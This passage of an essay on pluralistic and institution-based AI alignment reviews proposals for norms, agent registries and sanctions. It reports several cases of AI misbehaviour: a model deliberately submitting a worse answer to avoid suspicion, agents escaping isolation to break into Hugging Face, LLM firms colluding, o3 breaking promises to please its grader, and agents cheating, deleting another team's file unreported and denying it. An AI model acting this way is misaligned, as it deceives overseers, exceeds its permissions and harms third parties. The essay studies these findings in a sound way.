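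The quilt metaphor also makes communities look more separate than they are, as its inventors partly recognize. Norms often affect people outside the group that holds them. In one of their examples, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple belong to different communities but share a town and a legal system. An AI agent taking orders for the bakery could not resolve the dispute by identifying which community it was in.

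### Two assistants on one base model

Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. To show why the principles are needed, they use the example of two products, an assistant that gives technical support for a company and one that helps people write comedy. A mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from the comedy assistant but not from the support assistant. The table applies the principles to both products, with some invented details.

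| Principle | What it requires | Technical support | Comedy writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | Information about the situation, such as place, roles and recent events | The customer's product, region and problem | The audience, the venue and the kind of act |
| Community customization | Each community shapes the norms of the systems it uses, within wider limits | The company requires a formal tone | A comedy club decides which subjects are off limits |
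| Continual adaptation | Approval and disapproval keep updating the system | It drops a phrase that customers find patronizing | It stops suggesting a joke that has begun to offend |
| Polycentric governance | Several authorities share control, each with a defined role | The company sets the tone and a regulator sets rules on refunds | The writer picks the jokes and a broadcaster sets limits for television |

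Both products could run on the same base model, a general model that developers adapt for particular uses. The model's provider would maintain basic safety guardrails, and each assistant's developers would set the rest.

The case for contextual grounding is strong. Suppose a crude joke is worth 5 points to a comedy writer and −50 points to a support customer, and that one request in ten comes from a support customer and the rest from comedy writers. A system that can't tell them apart would average 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.5 points by including the joke, so it should always leave it out. One that can would include it only for the writers and average 4.5 points. According to Leibo and colleagues, general-purpose assistants sound bland because their designers have to choose defaults that suit the least forgiving setting.

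They conclude that many specialized systems would do better than one universal system, even if it were just as capable. But the example only shows that a system needs information about its context. A single model given a description of its current job could also give jokes to comedians and plain answers to customers. Unless some contexts require different training, the main difference between many systems and one well-informed system is who controls them.

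Researchers have begun to work on supplying context. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) trains a language model to state the cultural norms needed to understand an interaction. In one version, the model names the single most relevant norm and the part of the behaviour that departs from it, without judging the person. The training instructions include a warning that what a person did is not itself evidence of the local convention. That should help prevent the copying of personal habits that Wynn and colleagues observed. But the model must then already have learned the norm or get it from another source, which would be difficult with a custom known only to twelve people in a laboratory.

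Giving assistants more context also reduces privacy. The support assistant would be more tactful if told that a customer had just lost their job, and the comedy assistant would be more useful if told who would be in the audience. Leibo and colleagues accept that such data can identify people. They adopt the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its context. A customer may be happy for an assistant to use their location to find a repair shop, but not to pass it to an advertiser.

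They suggest technical safeguards, such as processing data on the user's own device, and clear rules about who may use the data. These would help users more than bystanders. An agent that reads a laboratory's group chat to learn its customs also collects messages from people who never agreed to use the agent, and keeping those messages on one member's laptop doesn't hide them from that member. Nissenbaum's view also becomes circular when it guides an AI system, because the system must learn a context's norms before it can determine which information it may collect to learn them.

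Continual adaptation also has a problem. In simulations by Vinitsky and colleagues, groups did well only when their classifiers stopped learning partway through training. Leibo and colleagues want feedback mechanisms that become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but do not describe how such a mechanism would work.

Community customization could reduce friction within a community while making it harder for different communities to understand one another. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a pluralistic assistant shouldn't simply agree when a user takes a side on a contested value question. It should be able to hold a different view under pressure, and the user should be able to tell whether it changed its position for a reason or to please them. An assistant that adopts a community's norms will probably agree with most of its members' views.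 *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that disagreement among the people who design AI systems can improve what they know. If so, developers lose some of that benefit when they sort people into groups that already agree.

### Judging an outcome in hindsight

The four principles describe how to make decisions, but not how to tell whether the results are good. One LessWrong reader proposed a standard under which AI systems first follow principles that most people find acceptable, so that nobody feels driven into a dangerous race to build a rival system. Within those limits, the systems pursue outcomes that people would be happier with in hindsight than they would have been with the alternatives.

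Leibo answered that people can't coordinate around something they will know only in hindsight, and that an estimate made in advance would leave some groups feeling unrepresented. The reader replied that the standard was for comparing two courses of action that involve about the same amount of coordination, not for helping people coordinate. Estimating how happy people would be seemed feasible to the reader.

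The reader has the stronger argument in this exchange, because the patchwork view needs some way to judge its own procedures. Leibo and colleagues count coercion among the sources of stability, so we can't tell from stability alone whether a settlement is fair or was imposed by threat.

A stronger objection than Leibo's is that people's wants adapt to what they get. The hindsight test works for Fred and the diamond because opening a box doesn't change what he wants. It works less well for a town choosing between two kinds of school, since each kind might produce adults who are glad they went there.

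### Shared procedures and common guardrails

If every community must accept the same courts, elections or rules of negotiation, the patchwork view may have a single objective. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely shared procedural norms and on a general condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these as practical principles that people developed in particular political systems, not as timeless values. One LessWrong reader asked whether they actually wanted a thin global morality that keeps conflict at an acceptable level.

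Replacing alignment with human values with the question "How can we live together?" does seem to set an objective, since the question assumes that living together is the aim. Arrangements are also judged largely by whether they prevent destructive conflict. But this aim is much less demanding than a utility function, which would rank every possible outcome against every other. A rule that people must settle disputes without violence excludes some outcomes and leaves people to decide among the rest.

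The choice of procedure can largely determine the result, though. In the laboratory with five residents and seven visitors, a majority vote would probably abolish the rule that visitors book last, but the rule would probably survive if the people who maintain the instrument decided. People who disagree about the result therefore have a reason to disagree about the procedure too.

Despite the contrast between them, the patchwork view and Yudkowsky's both favour a limited set of common rules with room for variety. Yudkowsky imagined that humanity's extrapolated volition might settle on a few background rules that people could understand, instead of arranging every detail of their lives. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the machine's starting point. He would derive the rules from a prediction of what people would want after long reflection, whereas Leibo and colleagues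 would leave them to institutions that people already have and can change.

The base model's guardrails pose a harder problem. They would apply to both assistants and to every other product built on the same model, in every community that used one. Some would be easy to defend. For example, both assistants should refuse equally firmly to help create a pandemic. But Leibo and colleagues also argue that even minimal ethical constraints reflect the thick morality of the people who design them. If they are right, a company that considered blasphemy or nudity a basic safety matter could use guardrails to impose its view on communities that did not.

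They do not specify which guardrails count as fundamental. A narrow set covering mass violence would leave the patchwork mostly intact, while a broad one would bring back the single standard they object to. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) reaches a similar point from the economics of delegation. It treats alignment as a governance problem that people can manage but never finally solve, and argues that once values differ between communities, the central questions are whose values count and who decides. Polycentric governance would spread the power to decide among users, developers, platforms and regulators. But someone still has to settle their disagreements about guardrails, and under the proposed design the provider of the base model controls the guardrails for everyone.

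## Institutions that AI agents could consult and help enforce

When people disagree about what an AI agent may do, the company that provides the model usually decides. In their 2026 essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose giving that decision to institutions that answer to the community. Agents could look up these institutions' rulings while they work. The essay also proposes that agents help enforce the rulings, for example by refusing to deal with firms that break them.

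### Why competent agents would still need rulings

Normative competence lets an agent predict how a community will react, but some cases are so new or so disputed that the community has no settled reaction. A purchasing manager unsure whether to keep buying from a supplier accused of tax evasion can follow the news, ask colleagues or call a lawyer. An agent that places thousands of orders a day can't wait for a lawyer, and its owner probably deployed it to avoid dealing with such questions.

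Agents that guessed separately would also sanction unpredictably. If the agents of 30 retailers out of 100 dropped the accused supplier and the other 70 kept buying, the supplier would suffer, but other suppliers would learn little about what to avoid. Like the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the agents would need a common source of rulings. Courts are one such source, but they may take a year to decide whether the supplier owes the tax.

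### Certificates, ratings and registries

Some online institutions already classify people, firms or files in a form that software can read. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest adapting them.

| Institution | What it does now | What it could do for agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Confirms a website's identity and can withdraw the certificate | Vouch for an agent's identity, abilities or compliance with a standard | It has no way to check how an agent behaves |
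| Reputation network | Collects ratings of sellers and drivers | Record how an agent behaved in past deals | An owner can replace a badly rated agent |
| Registry of forbidden material | Stores digital fingerprints of known child abuse images so that platforms can block copies | Flag other illegal material, or lessons that parents and teachers reject | It recognizes files, not conduct |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-authored, argues that training agents to behave well is useful but not enough, and that agents also need protocols outside the model.

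Ratings work on people partly because people can't easily change their identities. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that an agent can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, and therefore proposes holding the person or organization that operates it accountable. A retailer whose agent cheated suppliers would then keep the bad rating after switching agents.

### Model Specification Institutions

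None of these systems can determine whether an unfamiliar action is acceptable. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose Model Specification Institutions to do this. These could be citizens' assemblies, expert panels, digital juries or oversight boards. Their members would be chosen through a democratically determined process rather than by AI developers, as the law determines how judges and juries are selected.

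Each institution would produce several things for agents to use:

- a public model specification that sets out the standards
- a collection of example cases that show what complies with the document
- reward models that developers could use to train agents on the same standards
- a live service that agents could query when the document doesn't settle a case.

In another of the essay's examples, the retailer's purchasing agent has instructions to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability. A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. An agent that weighed only likely penalties might give in, since the official may be able to delay a building permit and the supplier can do little.

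Now suppose the retailers' trade association has set up a Model Specification Institution whose document commits members to keeping political pressure out of their choice of suppliers. The agent can infer from this general rule that it should keep buying. The rule also protects the retailer, which can tell the official that every member's agent follows the same policy, and it's harder to retaliate against a whole association than against one shop.

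The document would help less if the official accused the supplier of unfair labour practices. The agent would need to know whether a court or regulator had confirmed the accusation, and whether people disputed the regulation itself. It could look for a similar example case or query the live service. The service might ask a human jury, but more often it would return a model's prediction of what such a jury would decide. The institution would regularly give real cases to human juries and use their verdicts to keep the predictions accurate.

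Most answers would therefore come from a model trained on human judgments, so the live service would closely resemble preference learning. It would differ in that a public process picks the judges, the judges keep issuing new verdicts, and everyone can consult the same answers. These are advantages, but the model would still make mistakes. If agents sent a million queries a day and the model matched a real jury 99% of the time, it would give 10,000 wrong answers a day.

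The trade association is also a weak example of democratic control. Retailers could choose whether to join, so those most afraid of the official might stay out. Suppliers, whose livelihoods depend on the rulings, don't belong to it. A city or state could set up an institution that covered everybody, and Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest this for matters that the community doesn't want to leave to individual choice. Such an institution could tell agents whether a valid court order exists against a firm, which is much easier to determine than whether a supplier has behaved badly.

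### Legal infrastructure

Governments would need to know which models and agents exist before they could require them to consult anything. In the PNAS Perspective *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that debates about AI regulation focus on what the rules should be and neglect the systems that produce and apply them.

Hadfield would have developers register their most advanced models with the government, an idea she first published in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would disclose in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that somebody may legally work. If the government discovered a serious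 danger, it could use what Hadfield calls an "off-switch" and suspend the registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model.

The switch works only if customers check, so it would do little about people who download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and run it themselves. Hadfield, writing in mid-2025, thought such models were still too small to count as frontier models. By mid-2026 they were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, so this gap in the switch's coverage is now serious.

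Hadfield wants agents to be registered, as companies are, with public, durable and traceable identification. A company doing business in a US state has to register a name and address where others can serve legal papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down the shareholders. No comparable requirement exists for an agent that spends several days signing contracts on its own. The buyer whom Meta's agent Muse sent to Matt Robb's house had no register where he could find out that he was dealing with software or who was responsible for it. She thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to sue and be sued in their own names, in which case they would also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

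Hadfield also proposes regulatory markets, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set required outcomes, such as fewer accidents from self-driving cars than from human drivers, and license several private regulators to work out how companies should achieve those outcomes. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and meet its requirements. Competition among the regulators should attract investment in better ways of testing and monitoring AI, which governments find hard to develop because AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge.

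Companies might hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence and all its customers, but concedes that the scheme depends entirely on how well the government supervises the regulators. Such supervision seems feasible for road accidents, which a government can count. It would be much harder for the risk that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon, because years could pass without an attack even if the regulator was doing its job badly.

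### Agent identification in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several governments and legislators had taken up agent registration, mostly as proposals. In Estonia, a draft law would let people register an "agent code" so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the government first planned to let companies register too and to allow several agents per person, but then narrowed the scheme to one agent per individual, to begin with. Experts warned that even this could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. The narrower scheme would also leave out a company's purchasing agent, the kind of agent Hadfield's argument is mostly about.

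US Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Warner also wants agents to act like fiduciaries, which would require them to put their users' interests first. This would help users more than other people affected by the agents. In September 2026, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes its aim as national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

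Companies have moved faster than legislators. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests, so websites can verify where they came from. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so stolen credentials cannot be used elsewhere. But adoption is uneven, and some popular agents ignore even the files where websites list what automated visitors may access.

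These tools identify software to websites, but an outsider harmed by that software may still not know whom to sue. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* predicts that market incentives will produce systems that help agents and websites deal with each other, because both sides benefit. It argues that government is needed more where a provider's interests differ from its users', for instance if default spending limits are too high. By the same reasoning, markets will probably undersupply identification that protects outsiders, since neither a provider nor a user gains much from being easy to sue.

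Hadfield and her co-authors return to the subject in *We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents*, written for AI Frontiers after a workshop in August 2026. Besides agent IDs, they propose "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. They also propose limiting what agents can do in the financial system, so that a rogue agent could not easily acquire large sums.

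### Whether agents should punish

The most contested part of Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's proposal is that agents should sanction violators themselves. They worry that people will have less reason to obey the law if agents indifferent to violations replace human partners who would have objected.

Suppose a supplier can save $6,000 by ignoring a court judgment, but loses $100 for each customer who stops buying as a result. If the purchasing managers of 80 customers would refuse to deal with such a firm, the supplier would lose $8,000, so it obeys. If half of those customers hand purchasing over to AI agents that consider only price and quality, the loss falls to $4,000, and the supplier makes more money by ignoring the judgment. The agents have broken no rule, and their owners may not notice that anything has changed.

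The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how much of the deterrence comes from trading partners. If bailiffs would collect the debt anyway, indifferent agents do little damage. Their indifference is more worrying where official enforcement is slow or absent, as it is for many everyday standards of business conduct.

Agents that did punish could all make the same mistake. If 1,000 purchasing managers each independently misjudge 2% of suppliers, an honest supplier loses about 20 customers. If 1,000 agents run on the same model and share its errors, one honest supplier in fifty loses all 1,000 customers at once, while the rest lose none. Current models also make strange mistakes, such as punishing generous players more than selfish ones in a public goods game.

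A supplier dropped by a purchasing manager can phone and argue, whereas an AI agent may just stop ordering. Törnberg recommends recorded reasons and independent appeals, but independence is hard to arrange when many agents share a model. If five independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, but if the five are copies that make identical errors, it is wrong in 10%, as often as a single reviewer.

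Whoever writes the specification would also have great power. The official in the supplier example, who failed to persuade one retailer to sanction the supplier, might try to influence the association's document instead, because one changed sentence could lead every member's agent to impose the sanction. Rival institutions would limit this power, but if their rulings conflicted, agents would lose the single scheme that makes their sanctions predictable. Competition law may also restrict agreements among rival retailers to boycott a supplier.

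Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept some limits. For example, they don't want agents to pressure business partners over their support for a political party. It would be safer for agents to refuse business with a firm only after a formal public finding, such as a revoked registration or an unpaid court judgment. The firm would already have had a hearing, and could win its customers back by paying. This would preserve less of the informal pressure the theory relies on, but agents would not have to decide for themselves who deserved punishment.

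### Institutions for populations of agents

Agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, and they can develop conventions that nobody intended. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found an unauthorized channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get information about the evaluation.

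Törnberg derives seven principles for governing such populations from research on human institutions. Several appear in MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that Törnberg designed and runs. Under the principles, operators must contribute reviews if they want their agents to publish, and reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Humans would set the research goals and decide which risks are acceptable. Törnberg suggests testing such rules by giving matched populations of agents the same tasks under different institutions, but reports no results yet.

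Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a more direct form of control. They doubt that training can guarantee an agent's goals, so they want to change agents' incentives while the agents are running. Their main tool is a governance graph, a public map of the states an agent can be in, such as "active" or "fined", and what moves it between them.

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea by having language models run two competing firms that repeatedly choose how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. For illustration, suppose each product's price is $100 minus half the total quantity, and a unit costs $40 to make. If both firms compete in both products, each price settles at $60 and each firm earns $1,600 a round. If they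 divide the market, each price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800.

The researchers compared firms with no rules, firms whose prompts included a written ban on collusion, and firms under a governance graph. Under the governance graph, a program without a language model checked for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a product. Another program then issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and temporary suspensions. Firms could earn back good standing. Each condition had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs.

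| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion for every model and every pair, but did not deter it reliably. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or sanction.

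The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because firms under the graph also received a notice every round about what the program was monitoring, their current status and how to recover. A condition with these notices but no fines would show whether information alone was enough. The collusion score also relies on the same two measures, market concentration and specialization, that the program used to detect violations. Firms could have improved their scores by learning to stay below its thresholds, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Lower profits aren't clear evidence of less collusion either, because they partly reflect the fines.

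The experiment is good evidence that language models respond better to enforced rules than to a ban in a prompt. But it tested only part of Hadfield's proposal, because a central program did all the punishing. Neither firm had to recognize a violation by the other or give up profit to sanction it.

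## Two objections: powerful AI systems and unjust rules

Fines reduced collusion between the simulated firms partly because a program checked what the firms produced and the firms had no other market to go to. One objection to the normative view of alignment is that people may not have such advantages over a very capable AI system. Another is that groups enforce cruel rules as firmly as good ones, so an AI agent that fits in may take part in cruelty.

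### Agents that sanctions cannot reach

The objection from powerful AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, selfish agents keep to a rule because breaking it would bring sanctions that outweigh the gain.
2. Sanctions outweigh the gain only if other people can detect the violation, can impose a penalty that hurts, and have something the violator needs.
3. A very capable AI system could hide its conduct, lose nothing it values from a penalty, and manage without human cooperation.
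4. Therefore, the threat of sanctions would not make such a system keep to the rules.

The seller example shows how easily deterrence can fail. Cheating saved the seller $6, and a joint boycott cost it $7.20. If the buyers missed more than one cheat in six, cheating would pay. If the seller could replace half of its lost sales elsewhere, the boycott would cost it only $3.60, and cheating would pay even if the buyers noticed every time.

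Today's AI systems still depend on people, who can retrain them or switch them off, but detecting misconduct is already a problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model got unauthorized access to the answers to a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

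On LessWrong, where Leibo and colleagues posted their argument for a patchwork of norms, one reader objected that discussing how to make chatbots polite without making them bland was "missing the point rather badly". The reader expected fully autonomous, superhuman AI before 2028, and thought humanity would lose control soon after AI's total thinking power exceeded that of humans. Humanity would then, in the reader's view, need an AI it could "literally trust with our lives".

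Leibo replied that rude chatbots are only today's most common example of conduct that doesn't suit its context. He said that as people let AI systems make more decisions, the possible harm from such conduct will "grow massively", and the lessons of moderating chatbots will apply to more powerful systems. The reader mostly accepted the theory and attributed the disagreement to different forecasts.

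The reader probably conceded too easily. Leibo's reply shows that his theory can describe an AI takeover as an extreme case of inappropriate conduct, but it doesn't identify anything that would prevent one. Moderation works on chatbots because developers can retrain or withdraw them, but the reader was worried about systems that nobody could retrain or withdraw.

### Preventing any one party from dominating

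Leibo and colleagues expect some agents to seek power in any system with many different members, human or artificial, and think it may be impossible to remove that drive from every agent. They think the main danger is a single party, or a close coalition, gaining overwhelming power. They would therefore put more effort into institutions that divide authority, monitor the powerful and sanction them. They see AI power-seeking as part of the same problem as the concentration of power among people, including people who work with AI systems.

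Suppose five AI systems each control a fifth of the computing power, money and equipment that would matter in a conflict. Any one that tried to take over would face the other four, which would hold 80% of the resources. If one system controlled 60%, the others could not stop it even together. The same would be true if three of the five were copies of one model and cooperated. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in.

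A balance of power also works badly against irreversible harm. If a system helped somebody release a dangerous virus, the others could punish it only afterwards.

This answer mostly fails once one system outmatches all the others. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, drawing on the political scientist David Stasavage, describe early democracies whose rulers could not coerce people, so those who disliked a ruler's decisions could refuse to cooperate or leave. Even a modern dictator needs police and officials who obey. An AI system that could do their work itself would not need anyone's consent, and courts and regulators could not constrain it. The answer is therefore a reason to prevent any one system from becoming dominant. If people failed to do so, they would have to rely on the system's own willingness to follow rules.

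But prevention requires people to enforce rules on one another, and here the normative view is more useful than its critics allow. Leibo and colleagues point out that people who agree on avoiding extinction still have to agree on who bears the costs, and stop anyone from benefiting without contributing. Suppose each of ten AI developers could spend $1 billion on a precaution worth $300 million to each of the ten. If all of them paid, each would get $3 billion of benefit for its $1 billion. But each would recover only $300 million from its own spending, so none would pay unless others penalized those who didn't. Unlike a superhuman AI, these developers are companies that governments can inspect and fine, and they need chips, staff and customers. A theory of how groups sanction their members therefore applies to the developers, even if it doesn't apply to the AI they build.

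### Following norms without fear

Another LessWrong reader thought humanity would most likely survive a superintelligent system that somehow came to think like a human and followed human norms without calculating the consequences. The reader added that getting a system to follow norms when nobody can sanction it isn't very different from giving it a bare minimum of human values, such as not killing people. This seems right. For a system that powerful, whether it is taught norms or values matters much less than whether it would keep following what it was taught.

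Showing a system how people behave may not be enough to make it adopt their norms. The same reader pointed out that a hunter who watches animals follow their society's norms does not adopt those norms, because humans have no inborn tendency to respect them.

Besides normative compliance, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents "to perceive the value to themselves" of a stable social order that helps them achieve their goals. That would motivate only an agent that benefits from the order, but the objection concerns one that could do without it. Their measure of compliance, sanction regret, could help developers notice that an agent breaks rules in secret, but it wouldn't make the agent stop.

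The theory of appropriateness offers more hope here. In that theory, people follow well-practised norms out of habit, and a language model trained on human writing might do the same. The reader who gave the hunter example thought the best hope for alignment was to preserve the human-like behaviour that models have before reinforcement learning changes them. If so, knowing which norms keep people from doing terrible things might help developers avoid training methods that damage those norms.

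### Compliance or pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives. In this training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two motives look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

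To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but could finish only by breaking that promise.

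The model was OpenAI's o3, at different stages of a training run meant only to improve its capabilities. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Rewards therefore shaped its behaviour very effectively, but it seems to have learned normative competence without compliance. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

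The researchers also used trivial choices, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. They set the grader's supposed preference against that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or against an invented European Union law. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against all three, while its choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The invented law was deliberately obscure, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat a law it had good reason to take seriously.

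These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show that the models people use behave this way, but they do give the objection from powerful AI some experimental support. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that pleases graders only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue once the graders can't affect that goal. Safety training might not help, because it could teach the model what graders reward in particular situations without changing its motives.

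Other tests measure how often finished models cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with 25 scenarios in which an agent can complete an ordinary task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reported rate, at 62.8%.

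Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a model could have a low rate either because it respects rules or because it is good at recognizing tests. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), models in the institute's cybersecurity tests often failed to admit cheating when questioned, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute reported in December that frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor.

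Sanctions may not teach onlookers much either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When the same cheat was labelled as rejected, most agents still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

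In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, a public rejection should show everyone what to avoid. These agents apparently treated the cheat as an example to follow and gave the rejection little weight, much as the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiments copied habits that nobody enforced. But a rejection is a mild penalty, and the fines in the collusion experiment had a larger effect. Vaid's results are therefore better evidence against relying on disapproval alone than against sanctions in general.

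### Rules that hardly anyone supports

If developers built an agent that followed a group's rules even when nobody could punish it, they would largely answer the objection from powerful AI, but the agent would follow cruel rules just as reliably. Punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour, so the agent could not infer that a rule was good from how firmly it was enforced.

An AI system that saw people follow and enforce a rule could not conclude that they wanted it. In 2005, the sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy published a model they called the emperor's dilemma, after Hans Christian Andersen's story about an emperor's imaginary clothes. In the model, a few true believers follow a rule and press others to follow it. Everyone else privately but weakly opposes it. These doubters comply if enough of the people they can observe enforce the rule, and under greater pressure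 they start to enforce it too.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has ten believers. A doubter complies if at least 10% of the people they observe enforce the rule, and joins in enforcing it at 20%. If everyone can observe everyone else, only about 1% of the people a doubter sees are enforcers, so no doubter complies. The result changes if people live on a grid, see only their eight nearest neighbours, and two believers live side by side. Four doubters then have both believers as neighbours, and because two of the eight people they see (25%) are enforcers, they start enforcing the rule too. Their neighbours come under the same pressure, and the rule spreads through the town although 99% of its people oppose it.

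Centola, Willer and Macy likewise found that an unpopular rule could not take over when everyone observed everyone, but could spread when people saw only their neighbours. Adding links between distant parts of the network made the rule less likely to spread.

Experiments that Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy published in 2009 suggest why doubters enforce such rules. People who had given in to social pressure when judging wines or a piece of academic writing then publicly criticized the one person who disagreed with the group. In a further study, observers took such enforcement as a sign of sincere support. Doubters can therefore hide their doubts by enforcing the rule, which makes it harder for the next person to object. Criticizing someone's taste in wine is much milder than persecution, so the experiments don't show how many cruel norms survive this way.

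AI agents that helped to enforce norms could make the problem worse. If one of each townsperson's eight contacts were an AI agent that enforced the rule, everyone would see at least 12.5% of their contacts enforcing it. Every doubter would then comply, even if no believers were left.

Agents could also help to end such a rule by asking people privately what they think. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell list running a social media platform that provides accurate information about the distribution of views in a community as one task that people might give agents. But an agent that learned only from sanctions would have no reason to suspect that the rule was less popular than it appeared. Preference learning has a clear advantage here, because private ratings can reveal opposition that people hide from their neighbours.

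### When a community wants something terrible

Some cruel rules have sincere support. One LessWrong reader was attracted to the patchwork view but believed that "some things are just moral atrocities full stop". The reader would oppose such a practice rather than seek a compromise, even if a community considered it essential to its culture. The reader preferred Holden Karnofsky's "future-proof ethics", which they summarized as systematic reasoning, a thin form of utilitarianism and moral concern for every being that can feel.

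Defenders of the normative view can reply that it describes an ability and doesn't impose a duty to obey. An agent helping someone escape a forced marriage, for example, would have to predict what the family would notice and how they would react. This is a good defence of normative competence, but it doesn't justify complying with rules or helping to enforce them, which Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also ask for.

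They also argue that a legal order can change its rules without falling apart. For example, they write that we once did not require businesses "to provide service to customers of all races; today we do." Such a ruling might also end an emperor's dilemma quickly, because it would give everyone who privately opposed the old rule a safe reason to drop it. This is their best reply, at least for societies where the people a rule harms can get a hearing, but a legislature can introduce segregation by the same process it uses to abolish it.

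Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use a standard from democratic theory to tell good changes from bad ones. They define a democratic order as one whose institutions reflect values such as the equal worth and dignity of all, and respond to the people they govern. Communities can still differ widely within those limits. If a supplier's salesperson insults a racial group, for instance, one community might want its agents to avoid that supplier, while another might treat the remark as free speech with no bearing on business. The limits don't follow from Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which a scheme only has to serve the people whose help it needs.

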